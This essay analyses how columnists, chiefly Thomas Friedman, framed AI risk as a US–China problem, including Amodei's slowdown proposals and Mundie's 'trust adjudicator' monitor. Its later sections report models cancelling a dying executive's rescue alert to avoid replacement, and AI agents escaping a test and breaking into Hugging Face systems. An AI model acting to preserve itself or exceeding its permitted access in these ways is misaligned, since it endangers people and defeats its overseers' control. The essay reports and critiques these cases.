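# How foreign-affairs columnists framed AI risk through United States–China relations

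## Who are these columnists, and what does a reader need to know first?

Since 2023, several American newspaper columnists who write about world affairs have treated dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) as a problem between the United States and China, but they have drawn opposite conclusions. Thomas Friedman (2026), in *It's time to cry wolf over AI*, called for AI development to slow down until the two countries agree on safeguards. In a column from the same two weeks of September 2026, Marc Thiessen called a slowdown the real danger because it could let China win.

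Friedman writes for The New York Times and Thiessen for The Washington Post. Neither builds AI systems or reports on them for a living. They usually write about relations between states, so they tend to look there for both AI's dangers and the solutions.

### What a foreign-affairs columnist does

A columnist writes a regular signed column that argues a point of view. Foreign-affairs columnists usually travel and have access to officials, and their columns are often syndicated, meaning that other newspapers reprint them. Friedman wrote his September column ahead of a summit in Washington between President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. The Oman Observer had printed it by the day before the summit, and an Indian newspaper, DT Next, also carried it.

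In an aside that shows his access, Friedman cites "sources" who told him that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has looked deeply into AI and has been talking to the Chinese. That's worth knowing if it's right, but readers can't check it.

Unlike a columnist, a technology reporter is supposed to check claims against documents and with the people who build the systems, and to keep personal opinion out of the article. Friedman gets much of his technical information second-hand. In the September column, it comes largely from Eric Beinhocker, who directs an economics institute at Oxford, and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who calls AI "a new species". Friedman relies on his own newspaper's reporters for Trump's reasons for dismissing the danger.

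The cognitive scientist Melanie Mitchell has objected to this habit in other columns by Friedman. According to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*, she says that his claims about approaching superintelligence lack scientific evidence, and that training data can explain examples such as an AI "teaching itself" a language. Her objection is a good reason to discount the anecdotes, but it doesn't settle whether the United States and China should agree on safeguards, a question on which a foreign-affairs columnist has some authority.

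(The line between the two jobs is blurry in practice. When the online newspaper The Free Press took on Patrick McGee, a reporter with a book about Apple in China behind him, its editors introduced McGee, in *China’s Robots vs. America’s Chatbots*, as the writer of a "first column".)

Columnists give their own opinions, while an editorial board is a group of editors and writers whose unsigned articles give the newspaper's position. Newsday, the Long Island newspaper, reprinted *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column on Chinese AI safety by Catherine Thorbecke (2026), with a notice that it reflects personal views. Similarly, Friedman's call for a slowdown is not the position of The New York Times.

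Outside contributors write a single opinion article and usually appear with an institution's name. Lilla Nora Kiss, a senior fellow at the National Association of Scholars, argued in The Washington Times in June 2026 that American "hesitation is a strategic advantage for China". Her point is close to Thiessen's. But unlike a contributor, whom readers may encounter only once, a columnist can return to an argument for years and change it as events require.

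### The terms

*Misuse* is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, as when a gang gets a model to write code for breaking into a bank. *Loss of control* is harm done by AI systems that act against the intentions of the people who built or run them, as when a system under test attacks computers that nobody told it to attack. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, drew roughly this distinction in an interview that Scott Galloway quotes in *Oppenheimer, Inc* (2026). Hinton put people misusing AI among the short-term risks and "these things taking over" among the longer-term ones.

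Friedman does not separate the misuse of AI from the loss of control over it. In one sentence of the September column, he describes AI as both "falling into the hands of rogue actors" and "beginning to manifest a will of its own". The two problems need different remedies. Governments can respond to misuse by pursuing the same criminals or by keeping the strongest models away from them, but neither measure does much about a model that its own developer can't control. A rival state may also misuse AI itself, while a system that escapes control could threaten the country that built it as much as any other.

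*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) has no settled definition, but it loosely means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. One such system could do the jobs of a tax accountant, a translator and a structural engineer about as well as people trained for each. McGee reports that American AI executives describe a more ambitious version, in which models "will master every subject in the human domain". *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, such as a system that could outdo every living mathematician and every living virologist.

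In this debate, *export controls* are US rules that restrict sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Such a rule might stop Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI chips, from shipping its best processors to a data centre in Shanghai. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, quotes a witness who told a committee in 2026 that supplying China with cutting-edge AI chips was like selling rockets to the Soviets during the space race.

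That comparison is also an example of *framing*, which means choosing which aspects of a problem to stress and so influencing which causes and remedies seem natural. If a columnist frames a chip as a rocket, selling it looks like treason. But the chip is also a commercial product, and a customer who can't buy it has a reason to learn to make it.

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes an older case. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook testified before the Senate after a scandal over the company's handling of its users' data. He warned senators that restricting American work on technologies like facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. This brought competition with China into a privacy hearing as a reason not to regulate. Transformer dates the American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's government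 published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

Specialists don't all accept the framing of AI as a race. The host of Brookings' China podcast, *The Beijing Brief* (2026), asked two guests whether it was the right frame. Kyle Chan said it "flattens everything". David Edelman saw a real political and economic drive behind the idea in China, but thought that in the United States it served more to justify policies after the fact.

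### The events behind the columns

The columnists were reacting to a fairly short run of events:

- October 2022: The US government restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them.
- November 2022: The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, and millions of people tried a conversational AI system for the first time.
- January 2025: DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day, the largest such loss in US history according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.
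- July 2025: The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race". It held more than 90 policy actions, by the count in Fox News' *We could win the AI war*, an opinion article.
- Spring 2026: Anthropic, an American AI company, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that warns about AI risk, calls Claude Mythos the first AI model to raise serious national security concerns.
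- Summer 2026: OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had left their test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. No human had ordered it, as an opinion article on the progressive news site Common Dreams recounts.

The chip controls, R1 and the Action Plan are mostly about which country is ahead, a familiar subject for anyone who writes about great powers. Mythos and the agents raise the question of what the systems can do and whether their makers can stop them. A columnist could still write about Mythos and the agents in terms of which country is ahead.

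### Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can catch up. The risks he names include misuse (cyberattacks and bioterrorism) and loss of control.

Amodei still thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense. The models of that time, he says, were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Two things changed his view of slowing down. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI. He says this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. The second is the Hugging Face incident. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents,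 more capable but no better behaved, could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He sees these systems up close, but the essay's opening pages give no calculation to support this fear. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the sort of continuing access that an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others.
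2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

None of this means halting development or letting China overtake the United States. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to protect American models against theft and unauthorised "distillation", which is training one model on the outputs of another. Sweta Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, describes him as standing between two fears, that moving too fast makes AI more dangerous and that moving too slowly gives China the advantage. In a sense, Amodei is trying to hold both Friedman's position and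 Thiessen's.

Amodei hopes that slowing down might buy "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, but 80,000 Hours puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones. If those numbers are roughly right, American companies that slowed down alone would lose their lead well before they gained the time he wants. So the plan seems to need either a wider lead, which the export controls are meant to create, or Chinese participation, a step Amodei expects to be much harder.

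Other AI executives welcomed the call. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and also promised to admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the call too, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public. But when a reporter asked President Trump the next day whether the industry should slow down, he replied that America was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Common Dreams.

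Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked why the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was then winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has something to gain if everyone agrees to slow down and keep their places. That doesn't make Amodei's reasons wrong, but it is a reason to want checks by people the companies don't choose. Columnists who take up Amodei's warning are also relying on someone with a stake in the outcome.

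### The warnings of November 2026

By late November the discussion had shifted to cyberattacks. Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen (2026) wrote in *Behind the Curtain*, their column for the news site Axios, that they had spoken to more than 50 leaders in government, business and the AI industry, all of whom expected constant and highly disruptive attacks on companies and critical infrastructure over the following 18 months. The hedge fund Bridgewater said it was managing money on the assumption of a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilising attack within a year.

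These are forecasts, mostly from people the column doesn't name. One person it does name runs Booz Allen, a contractor that sells cyber defence. Outages that month made the forecasts feel urgent, but VandeHei and Allen say most of the outages appear to have come from companies and government agencies trying to secure their own systems against future attacks.

A sequel to the September essay appeared the same month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned to American legislation and asked for risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a managed pace for the most advanced models. On China, he still supported both coordination on safety and firm export controls. He also still called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

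In early December the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, more than he argues, that careful work can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence so that it can set an example of safety along the way, and that its racing pulls other companies along.

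## How did Thomas Friedman's case for US–China trust on AI develop?

Thomas Friedman has argued since 2024 that the United States and China must work together to keep AI safe, but the danger he stresses keeps changing. In 2025 he wrote mostly about trade, and about products that neither country would trust if the other had made them. In May 2026 he worried about cyberattacks by small groups, and by September 2026 about AI systems that act on their own. He first asked for safeguards inside every AI system, and later also called for company liability and a slowdown.

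The columns first appeared in The New York Times. Newspapers abroad reprinted them, often under new headlines and sometimes with long passages cut, so readers in Muscat and New York could see rather different arguments.

### AI moves up the list

Friedman's interest began in March 2023, when Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, showed him GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. Mundie had it describe in 400 words a museum run by Friedman's wife, then redo the description in 200 words, in Arabic and Mandarin, as a Shakespearean sonnet, and as a poem whose lines ran through the alphabet. Friedman could barely sleep that night. The Oman Observer published his column about it as *Our new Promethean moment* (2023), and The Irish Times published it as *Everything, everywhere is going to change all at once* (2023).

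In that column, Friedman argued that AI was dangerous because it is "dual use", meaning that people can use it as a tool or as a weapon. He also worried that private companies were developing it for profit. Governments, by contrast, had developed nuclear energy and together set up controls on its spread, he wrote.

In The Irish Times' copy of the column, Friedman never names China. He refers to it only as one of the "competing superpowers" that he wants in a coalition with businesses, governments, social entrepreneurs and moral philosophers. He doesn't say what this coalition would decide or who would have to obey it, so it's hardly a remedy yet. But he kept the idea that no single party could manage AI alone. He also repeated a phrase about getting the best from AI and cushioning the worst, with small variations, in columns up to September 2026.

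Friedman (2023) returned to the subject that May in *We Are Opening the Lids on Two Giant Pandora's Boxes*, describing AI as one of two boxes humanity was opening without knowing what would fly out. After the 2024 election, he gave China a larger part in his argument. Raw Story's *'History will not look kindly'* quotes him predicting that voters and others would judge every leader, "but particularly the presidents of America and China", by how they handled the coming "A.I. storm".

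Friedman (2024) made his first full case for cooperation with China in December 2024, in *What I Learned Most From My Trip to China*. He listed "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three great challenges, along with climate change and the disorder that spreads from collapsing states. He gave similar reasons for needing China on all three: the two countries lead the world in AI, emit the most carbon and have the biggest navies. He could therefore have made the case for cooperation without AI. He also did not want the rivalry to end. He wrote that he hoped America was doing to China whatever China was doing to America when it came to hacking and the shadowing of ships and aircraft.

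Friedman proposed a new version of the Shanghai Communiqué, the 1972 document in which Richard Nixon and the Chinese leadership set out how their countries would restore relations. The new version would include rules for AI that the rest of the world would have to follow. Developers would put algorithms into every AI system to stop bad actors from using it destructively and to stop it from destroying the people who built it.

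That covers both misuse and loss of control. But Friedman describes what he would like an algorithm to achieve and doesn't say how anyone would write one. He is also imprecise about what the rules are for, describing artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "a sentient machine". Most definitions of AGI don't require a machine to feel anything, and a system could break into a power grid without having any experiences.

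Friedman found a small precedent in a summit in Peru, where President Biden and Xi had agreed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials told him that the 17-word statement took months to negotiate. He reasonably took it as a first step, but it covers a decision that both governments already controlled, and it places no limits on what a private company may build. The months of negotiation could equally be a reason for pessimism. The Oman Observer's abridged copy of *What I learned most from my trip to China* leaves the passage out.

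In this column, Friedman still used "trust" mostly to mean that people in the two countries knew each other. He reported that about 1,100 American students were in China, down from around 15,000 a decade earlier. The American ambassador told him that students, tourists and friendships were the "ballast" of the relationship. Over the next year, Friedman began using "trust" to mean something engineers could install in a machine.

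By March 2025, Friedman had put AI ahead of everything else on the US–China agenda. In a column that the Oman Observer ran as *Create a global architecture of trust, governance over AI* (2025), he urged Trump and Xi to set aside tariffs, trade and Taiwan, which he called "the golden oldies", and meet at once to discuss the birth of AGI. He said their two countries were the closest to bringing about this "earthshaking event". DeepSeek had released R1 two months earlier, which gave American readers a new reason to believe that China was close. Friedman proposed the architecture of trust named in the headline, and gave the details that September.

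### The soybeans argument

In Beijing that same March, Friedman told a group of Chinese economists about a nightmare he claimed to have had, in which by 2030 the two countries had nothing left to trade but American soybeans and Chinese soy sauce. The joke became the centre of his longest treatment of the subject, *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, which the Australian news site The Nightly reprinted, apparently in full.

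1. AI gets into everything. Friedman compares it to a vapour that seeps into watches, toasters, cars and pacemakers, all of which stay connected and keep collecting data.
2. Every product then raises the suspicion that TikTok raised. In 2020 Trump demanded that the app's Chinese owner sell it or face a ban, because it gathered Americans' locations and search histories and Beijing might use them. Friedman's own example is a Chinese artificial hip that learns how its owner moves. It might be the best hip in the world, and he still wouldn't let a surgeon put it in him unless the two countries had agreed on ethical rules for such devices.
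3. Trade shrinks to soybeans and soy sauce. Growth suffers, and each country retreats behind its own AI systems and its own standards.
4. AI also arms small groups. The app that tells an Indian farmer when to plant could help somebody else to poison every seed in his region. Friedman expects thieves, hackers and terrorists to destabilise America and China long before the two get around to fighting each other.
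5. AI may start to act on its own, in ways that neither its owner nor its maker wanted.
6. The United States and China therefore have to agree on safeguards for every AI system, even while they compete to build the best ones.

Friedman calls the combination of steps 4 and 5 "quadruple use". A man can use a robot to mow his lawn or to tear up his neighbour's, which is ordinary dual use. If the robot can decide for itself which to do, there are two more possibilities, making four. The term is a bit of a gimmick, but it separates misuse from loss of control, two risks that Friedman tends to conflate elsewhere.

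Friedman's evidence that AI itself could turn against people is an experiment he quotes from a Bloomberg article. Researchers working with Anthropic told leading AI models that an executive was about to replace them with a model that had different goals. The models then learned that the executive was unconscious in a server room and would soon die from heat and lack of oxygen. They could cancel the rescue alert, but had been instructed to do so only for false alarms. More than half of them cancelled it. Friedman concludes that models are "getting better at scheming against us". The result is disturbing, but the emergency was invented, and a single experiment can't show whether models are getting better at scheming.

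Friedman argues that the United States needs to work with China in particular because the two countries lead the field and everyone else will have to work with their systems. He adopts Mundie's proposal for a "trust adjudicator", a layer inside AI systems that would check each action against law and shared moral principles before allowing it. Three working groups, modeled on the nuclear talks with the Soviet Union, would handle the technology, the law and the diplomacy. Washington and Beijing would then tell other countries that anyone who wanted to trade or connect with their AI systems had to meet the same standard.

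Friedman is inconsistent about whether AI will bring the United States and China closer together. He opens by predicting that it will, because "They will have no choice." Much later, he concedes that this may be impossible, because the machines may already be too clever to control and Americans too divided to agree on anything. The concession is closer to the truth, because countries often fail to do things they badly need to do. Climate change, which was on his list in 2024, is an obvious example.

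### Does the trade argument support the catastrophe argument?

Friedman's two arguments propose the same remedy but rest on different fears. He refuses the Chinese hip because he fears what Beijing might do to him through it. When he writes about terrorists and rogue machines, he wants Washington and Beijing to fear a threat they share.

Either problem could be solved without the other. Even if the two governments agreed on how to certify AI products and trade recovered, a terrorist who had downloaded a free model could carry on as before, because he doesn't need a certified product. Americans might still refuse the hip if the two police forces started hunting hackers together. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 are an even clearer case. They got out of a test at OpenAI, which had built them, so they had never been exported and no rule about trustworthy imports would have applied.

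The first half of the column may make the trust Friedman calls for in the second half harder to build. If every connected product comes to look like TikTok, the two governments will trust each other less.

Enforcement is probably the best link between the arguments. A country that risks losing access to the American and Chinese markets has a strong reason to adopt the safeguards the two agree on, including those against catastrophe. That risk could sway governments and companies that want to sell there. It would do little to deter a man who wants to poison seeds, though it might leave him fewer unprotected models to use.

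Trade might also give the two governments an everyday motive to start talking, since lost sales are easier to see than a disaster that hasn't happened, but only if both governments regard less trade as a loss. Friedman writes that Democrats and Republicans are competing to "decouple the fastest". A politician who wants that would see it as a success if America bought nothing from China except soy sauce.

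Friedman's warning about soybeans predates his argument about AI. Wenxuecity's *《纽约时报》专栏作家弗里德曼*, a hostile Chinese-language blog post, quotes an earlier column in which he warned that the world wouldn't let China make everything and import only soybeans and potatoes. He was complaining about China's trade surplus, not AI. In 2025 he raised the worry about trade again, this time with AI as the cause. The worry may well be sound, but the case for preventing a catastrophe shouldn't depend on it, and in the spring of 2026 Friedman made that case while barely mentioning imports.

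### May 2026: a common foe

Friedman wrote *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (2026) for The New York Times on the occasion of a summit between Trump and Xi in Beijing, a few weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. He wrote that "Two guys in a cave with a laptop", a satellite link and the latest AI could attack the critical infrastructure of any society.

Mundie explained why this should bring the two countries together. For years, he said, each had planted malicious software in the other's networks, and both were careful because each knew that if it cut the other's power, it would lose its own. A small gang has no power grid to lose, so it could attack either country without fearing that kind of retaliation. American and Chinese companies were the first to build such systems, so Mundie thought their governments had to lead in controlling who gets them and building defences.

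This argument is tighter than the one about soybeans. Friedman names one danger, explains why the old protection fails against it, and asks for cooperation "if only on this narrow issue". Neither side has to think well of the other, because two governments that are spying on each other could both want to keep a powerful hacking tool away from criminals.

Friedman proposed that the "G2", his name for the United States and China, work with an "I7" of four American companies (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance). But he didn't say what the nine parties would agree to do, or what would happen if one refused. He also praised Trump for reportedly considering government oversight of models before their release, which the United States could do without China.

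The men in the cave would also have had to get hold of a model first, because Anthropic and OpenAI had limited the distribution of their strongest ones. Friedman thought it was only a matter of time before those models leaked, if they hadn't already. That's plausible, but it is a forecast, and his account of what the models could do relies on the companies that made them.

Friedman compared this to 1972, when Nixon and Mao Zedong drew together against the Soviet Union. The comparison is weaker than he suggests. The Soviet Union was a third country that both leaders opposed, but the United States and China are both building AI and making money from it, and each has reason to suspect that the other hopes to use it against them. By Friedman's own account, Chinese companies also didn't yet have models of this kind, so Beijing might have wondered whether Washington wanted to control a danger or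 protect a lead.

Many readers outside the United States never saw the deterrence argument. The Oman Observer's *US, China have a common foe. It’s not the USSR* (2026) stops before Mundie appears, at the sentence "There is no more road." It has the alarm and the general call for guardrails, but not the explanation of why the old deterrence fails, nor the plan for the G2 and the I7. (It also has "fighters" where the American text has "terrorists".)

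### September 2026: slow it down

Four months later Friedman was more alarmed and less hopeful. He had written a year earlier that the United States and China would have no choice but to collaborate deeply on AI. He now admitted that they trusted each other so little, and had so much at stake, that such collaboration "would take a miracle".

Friedman now asked for two things in order. He would "stand down" once the two countries were helping to defend water systems, power grids and the internet, at home and around the world, against the danger he had described in May. But he would be relieved only when they and their companies had a long-term plan to keep AI systems from creating cyber, biological, nuclear or financial catastrophes "on their own". This second request went beyond his May warning, in which the attackers were people with laptops rather than the AI systems themselves.

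Friedman relied for this on Beinhocker, his source at Oxford, who said that the latest models had shown a capacity for "self-improvement, self-replication and self-preservation", a combination that was potentially impossible to control. Friedman gives no example of a model doing any of these. He could by then have cited the agents at Hugging Face. They would have been better evidence than a list of abilities, though they would not have proved that control is impossible.

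Friedman doesn't make clear who should slow down, or for how long. If an agreement would take a miracle, a slowdown that lasts until an agreement is reached might last a very long time. He also doesn't say whether American companies should slow down first if Chinese ones keep going, which is the question his opponents care about most. To justify the slowdown, he cites the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, who had written that there are few mechanisms for regulating the *bad uses* of AI. This is an odd fit, because it's a reason to worry about criminals and careless companies more than about machines that act on their own.

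The more concrete proposal, from Beinhocker, was that a company should be legally liable when its AI agent does something bad. Friedman thought this might be the best way to slow the companies down in the near term, and he was pleased that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had ruled out a legal shield for them. Friedman blamed the harm done by social networks on the lack of such liability, and on his and others' belief that the founders meant well.

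American courts can make American companies pay for the harm they cause without Beijing's permission, though Friedman hopes that "China does the same". After two years of insisting that safety depended on both countries, he had found a remedy that worked, at least in part, without an agreement. The remedy is limited, because a company could pay for a ruined database but not for a pandemic, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to stop a criminal who runs a free model at home.

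This column also returned to trust, but between customers and companies. Beinhocker argued that people board planes and swallow pills because they know regulators have checked them, and that airlines and drug makers grew large as a result. This is a better market argument than the one about soybeans because it counters the claim that regulation kills innovation, and it applies whether or not China joins in.

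Friedman also seems to have changed his mind about who should supervise AI. In 2025 he accepted Mundie's principle that "Only AI can regulate AI", on the grounds that humans are too slow. In 2026 he endorsed Beinhocker's demand for a human in the loop until people can guarantee that AI systems will behave. The two positions could be reconciled by having a person approve the most serious actions while software checks the rest. But if the machines are as fast as Friedman says, a person who has to approve their actions will either slow them down a great deal or approve things without understanding them. Someone who wants a slowdown might accept the delay.

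In Argentina, La Nación ran Friedman (2026) under the headline *Controlar la IA es ahora más importante que la rivalidad* ("Controlling AI is now more important than the rivalry"). The headline goes a little further than the column DT Next printed the same week, in which Friedman still expected the two countries to compete.

### November 2026: a storm and some leverage

After another trip to China, Friedman named 2027 as the year when the two governments would have to act. El País of Uruguay introduced *El gran cambio que se viene en las relaciones USA-China* (Friedman, 2026) with the prediction that both countries would fully grasp the scale of AI that year, as an astonishing opportunity and an unprecedented threat.

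Global Times' *What is the real variable in China-US ties in the AI era?*, by a senior editor at the People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, summarizes Friedman's argument and then disputes it. By the editor's account, Friedman thinks AI is pushing the two countries together by giving them common enemies in scammers, hackers and models that spin out of control. It is also pulling them apart, because it makes Chinese factories more efficient, which keeps widening the rift over trade. He thinks a "perfect AI storm" around 2027 may force the two countries to discuss regulation. In the meantime, he thinks America should "rebuild its leverage" by governing seriously, making products at competitive cost and planning for the long term.

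This is an opponent's summary, and it may make Friedman sound more combative than he is. If it's accurate, he has moved some way from his 2025 position. Trade and the risk of catastrophe pull in opposite directions, whereas in the soybeans column both were reasons to cooperate. He now expects a crisis, rather than good arguments, to get the two governments to negotiate, and he wants America to have something to bargain with when that happens.

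A crisis might push the United States and China to agree, as governments sometimes do after a fright. But a serious attack could also lead each to blame the other, especially if nobody can tell at first who or what was behind it. That risk is a good reason to act before something very bad happens, as Friedman had wanted in September.

### Mundie's part

In 2025 Friedman called Mundie "my friend and AI adviser" and a partner in forming the thesis, and said he had relied heavily on Mundie's thinking. By May 2026 he was calling Mundie his "tutor and partner". Mundie had written *Genesis*, a book about AI, with Henry Kissinger and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, and he takes part in a dialogue between American and Chinese experts. He told Friedman that the Chinese often seem far more worried about AI's dangers than many people in American industry or government. The claim matters to anyone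 who hopes for a deal, but it's one participant's impression of the sort of people who attend such dialogues.

flyingpenguin's *Existential AI Threat Friedman Warns About is Craig Mundie*, a scathing post on a personal blog, complains that Friedman has no second opinion on technology and wouldn't know what to ask if he wanted one. It lists products and technologies that Mundie supposedly misjudged, including WebTV and the Pocket PC. Being wrong about the Pocket PC tells us very little about whether someone is right about AI. Nor is it quite true that Friedman consults nobody else, given that he quotes Geoffrey Hinton in 2025 and leans on Beinhocker in 2026.

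The complaint has more force when applied to the remedy. In 2023 Mundie told Friedman that AI was probably humanity's greatest invention to date. He later told him that it was a new species, and then how the two superpowers should govern it. Both the alarm and the proposed safeguard came from Mundie, and Friedman, as a partner in the thesis, was badly placed to test either. Near the end of the 2025 column, Friedman did at least write that he and Mundie would love to hear from anyone with a better idea.

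## How would Friedman and Mundie's proposed AI referee work?

Craig Mundie's "trust adjudicator" would check each action an AI system tried to take, whether at a person's request or on its own initiative, against the written law of the country concerned. Where no law applied, it would use moral principles that people share almost everywhere. It would then allow or block the action. Friedman set out the plan in his soybeans column of September 2025, where he called the adjudicator an "internal referee".

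### How an action gets permission

The column gives very little engineering detail. Joly MacFie's mailing-list post, *Craig Mundie and Tom Friedman on global AI governance*, quotes a fuller account of the plan from an unnamed speaker. The speaker describes "a wrapper around an existing AI", meaning separate software that monitors what goes into a model and what the model is about to send out. The wrapper signs the outputs it approves and leaves the rest unsigned.

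The speaker doesn't explain what the signature is for, but a digital signature is useful only if somebody checks it. A bank could set its computers to refuse any unsigned payment order from an AI agent, and a power company could do the same for commands to its switches. A system without the referee could still produce the order, but the bank's computers wouldn't carry it out.

The rules would come from "a giant curated wiki". Each country would choose people to enter its rules on its own page, without negotiating them with anyone. An AI system operating in India, for example, would follow the Indian page. This fits Friedman's claim that neither China nor the United States would have to adopt the other's laws. He expects the rules to overlap a lot, since every major economy outlaws theft, murder and fraud.

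For cases that no written law covers, the referee would turn to *doxa*, a Greek term for beliefs that a community takes for granted. Friedman's examples include honesty, fairness and respect for human life. The summary of Mundie's *An Interview with Craig Mundie* (June 2025) also lists natural law as a test, but the column does not. Natural law usually means moral rules that bind everyone, whatever their government has enacted. Leaving it out could matter a good deal, because it is the test most likely to overrule a country's bad laws.

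Mundie's first principle is that only AI can regulate AI. In Marketplace's *Reimagining the long-term alignment of human and AI advancements* (2025), he traces the idea to conversations at OpenAI, where he had started working on long-term policy about six years earlier. He and a couple of others there couldn't see how to keep AI aligned with human interests in the long run without using an AI. He then spent about four years on a broader plan covering law, policy and diplomacy as well as technology. In the column, Friedman justifies the principle mostly on grounds of speed, comparing human institutions overseeing a fleet of autonomous drones to a dog regulating the New York Stock Exchange.

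The point about speed is partly right. Machines have to do much of the checking, because nobody can read every message that millions of AI agents send. But people could still write the rules, examine samples of the decisions and hear appeals.

Under the second principle, the participating countries would build the referee into every AI system they make. Under the third, the United States and China would negotiate through their three working groups. The diplomats would have to recruit other countries and find ways to protect members from those that refused to join.

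Members would form "a zone of trusted AI", and anyone who wanted to trade with them or connect to their systems would have to comply. Mundie told Marketplace that this would separate those who want to cooperate from those who don't, so that governments could put economic pressure on the second group. Yet in an interview with Starling Insights, a publication on governance and risk, he warned that a country that can only ban the technology it distrusts is heading for isolation. The zone would also be a ban, though outsiders could escape it by installing the referee. If China or the United States stayed out, the world would still split into two blocs.

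### One essay, two legal systems

Suppose a woman in Chicago asks her AI assistant to publish an essay in Chinese that accuses the Chinese government of hiding the death toll from a flood.

If she posts it on an American site, the referee checks it against American law. The First Amendment protects nearly all criticism of governments, so no law forbids the essay. Friedman doesn't say what happens next. The referee might approve the essay. But if it treats the lack of a prohibition as a gap in the law, it moves on to doxa, whose principles include honesty, and has to decide whether the essay is true before anybody can read it. American courts are especially hostile to government demands to approve speech before publication, so Congress might not be able to require this check.

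If a man in Shanghai asks the same assistant to publish the same essay, the outcome depends on how Chinese officials reconcile two laws on their page. Chinese criminal law punishes inciting subversion of state power, while China's constitution gives citizens a right to criticise state organs. The officials would presumably have the referee block the essay. That would be consistent with the proposal, because Friedman wants every AI system to obey the rules of its host country, wherever its developer is based. But an American company would then be enforcing Chinese censorship under an agreement that the US government had signed.

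The scheme has a serious problem when the woman in Chicago posts her essay on a site in Shanghai. The speaker MacFie quotes says that an AI would apply the rules of the "virtual sovereign environment" in which it operates, but this case involves two such environments. Applying the stricter country's law would let Beijing veto essays written in Chicago, while applying the law of the author's location would require Beijing to let in essays that it forbids its own citizens to write. The two governments would have to negotiate a rule for such cases, even though the wiki was attractive because it required no negotiation.

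American and Chinese laws conflict much less over poisoning crops or shutting down a hospital's electricity, which are crimes in both countries. So the referee makes most sense if it covers a short list of very serious acts rather than everything any law forbids.

Even with a short list, the referee would need to know facts it can't observe. An order for fertiliser may look the same whether it comes from a farmer or a bomb maker, and a careful criminal can split a plot into requests that each look harmless. LawAI, a legal research institute, has published work on "law-following AI" and says it is helping to start a field of research on the idea, whereas Friedman writes as though the referee could simply look up the law.

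### The fables experiment

Doxa is harder to look up because nobody has written it all down. When Mundie spoke at Oxford in January 2025, the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield asked how anyone could convey human values to a machine that lacks the senses and instincts through which people grasp them. Lang reports in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* that Mundie suggested anchoring the constraints in doxa, which Lang describes as a set of "ineffable" presuppositions found across cultures. If these presuppositions can't be put into words, someone still has to find a way to convey them to the machine.

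Around March 2025, Mundie and several colleagues trained a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) on 200 fables from two countries to give it what Friedman calls "rudimentary" moral reasoning. Friedman compares this to teaching a young child, and says he learned that lying was wrong from the tale of George Washington and the cherry tree. He reports only Mundie's view of the results, which was that the experiment was small but "showed promise".

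Mundie and his colleagues don't appear to have published the experiment or any technical description of the adjudicator. Friedman doesn't name the two countries or the model, or say how it was tested. Without a comparison, it's hard to know what "promise" means. Large language models are usually trained on thousands of stories and a great deal of moral philosophy before any extra training, so a model that explains a fable well may already have been able to do so. A useful test would give the model new cases, preferably including some where the two countries' fables support different answers, and compare its judgements with those of the same model before the extra training.

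The column also gives a reason to doubt that a lack of moral knowledge is the problem. In the server-room experiment, the models that cancelled the executive's rescue described this as a way to avoid replacement, and nothing in Friedman's account suggests they mistook the alert for a false alarm. A separate referee might do better because nobody would be threatening to replace it, but the fables experiment, as Friedman describes it, didn't test that.

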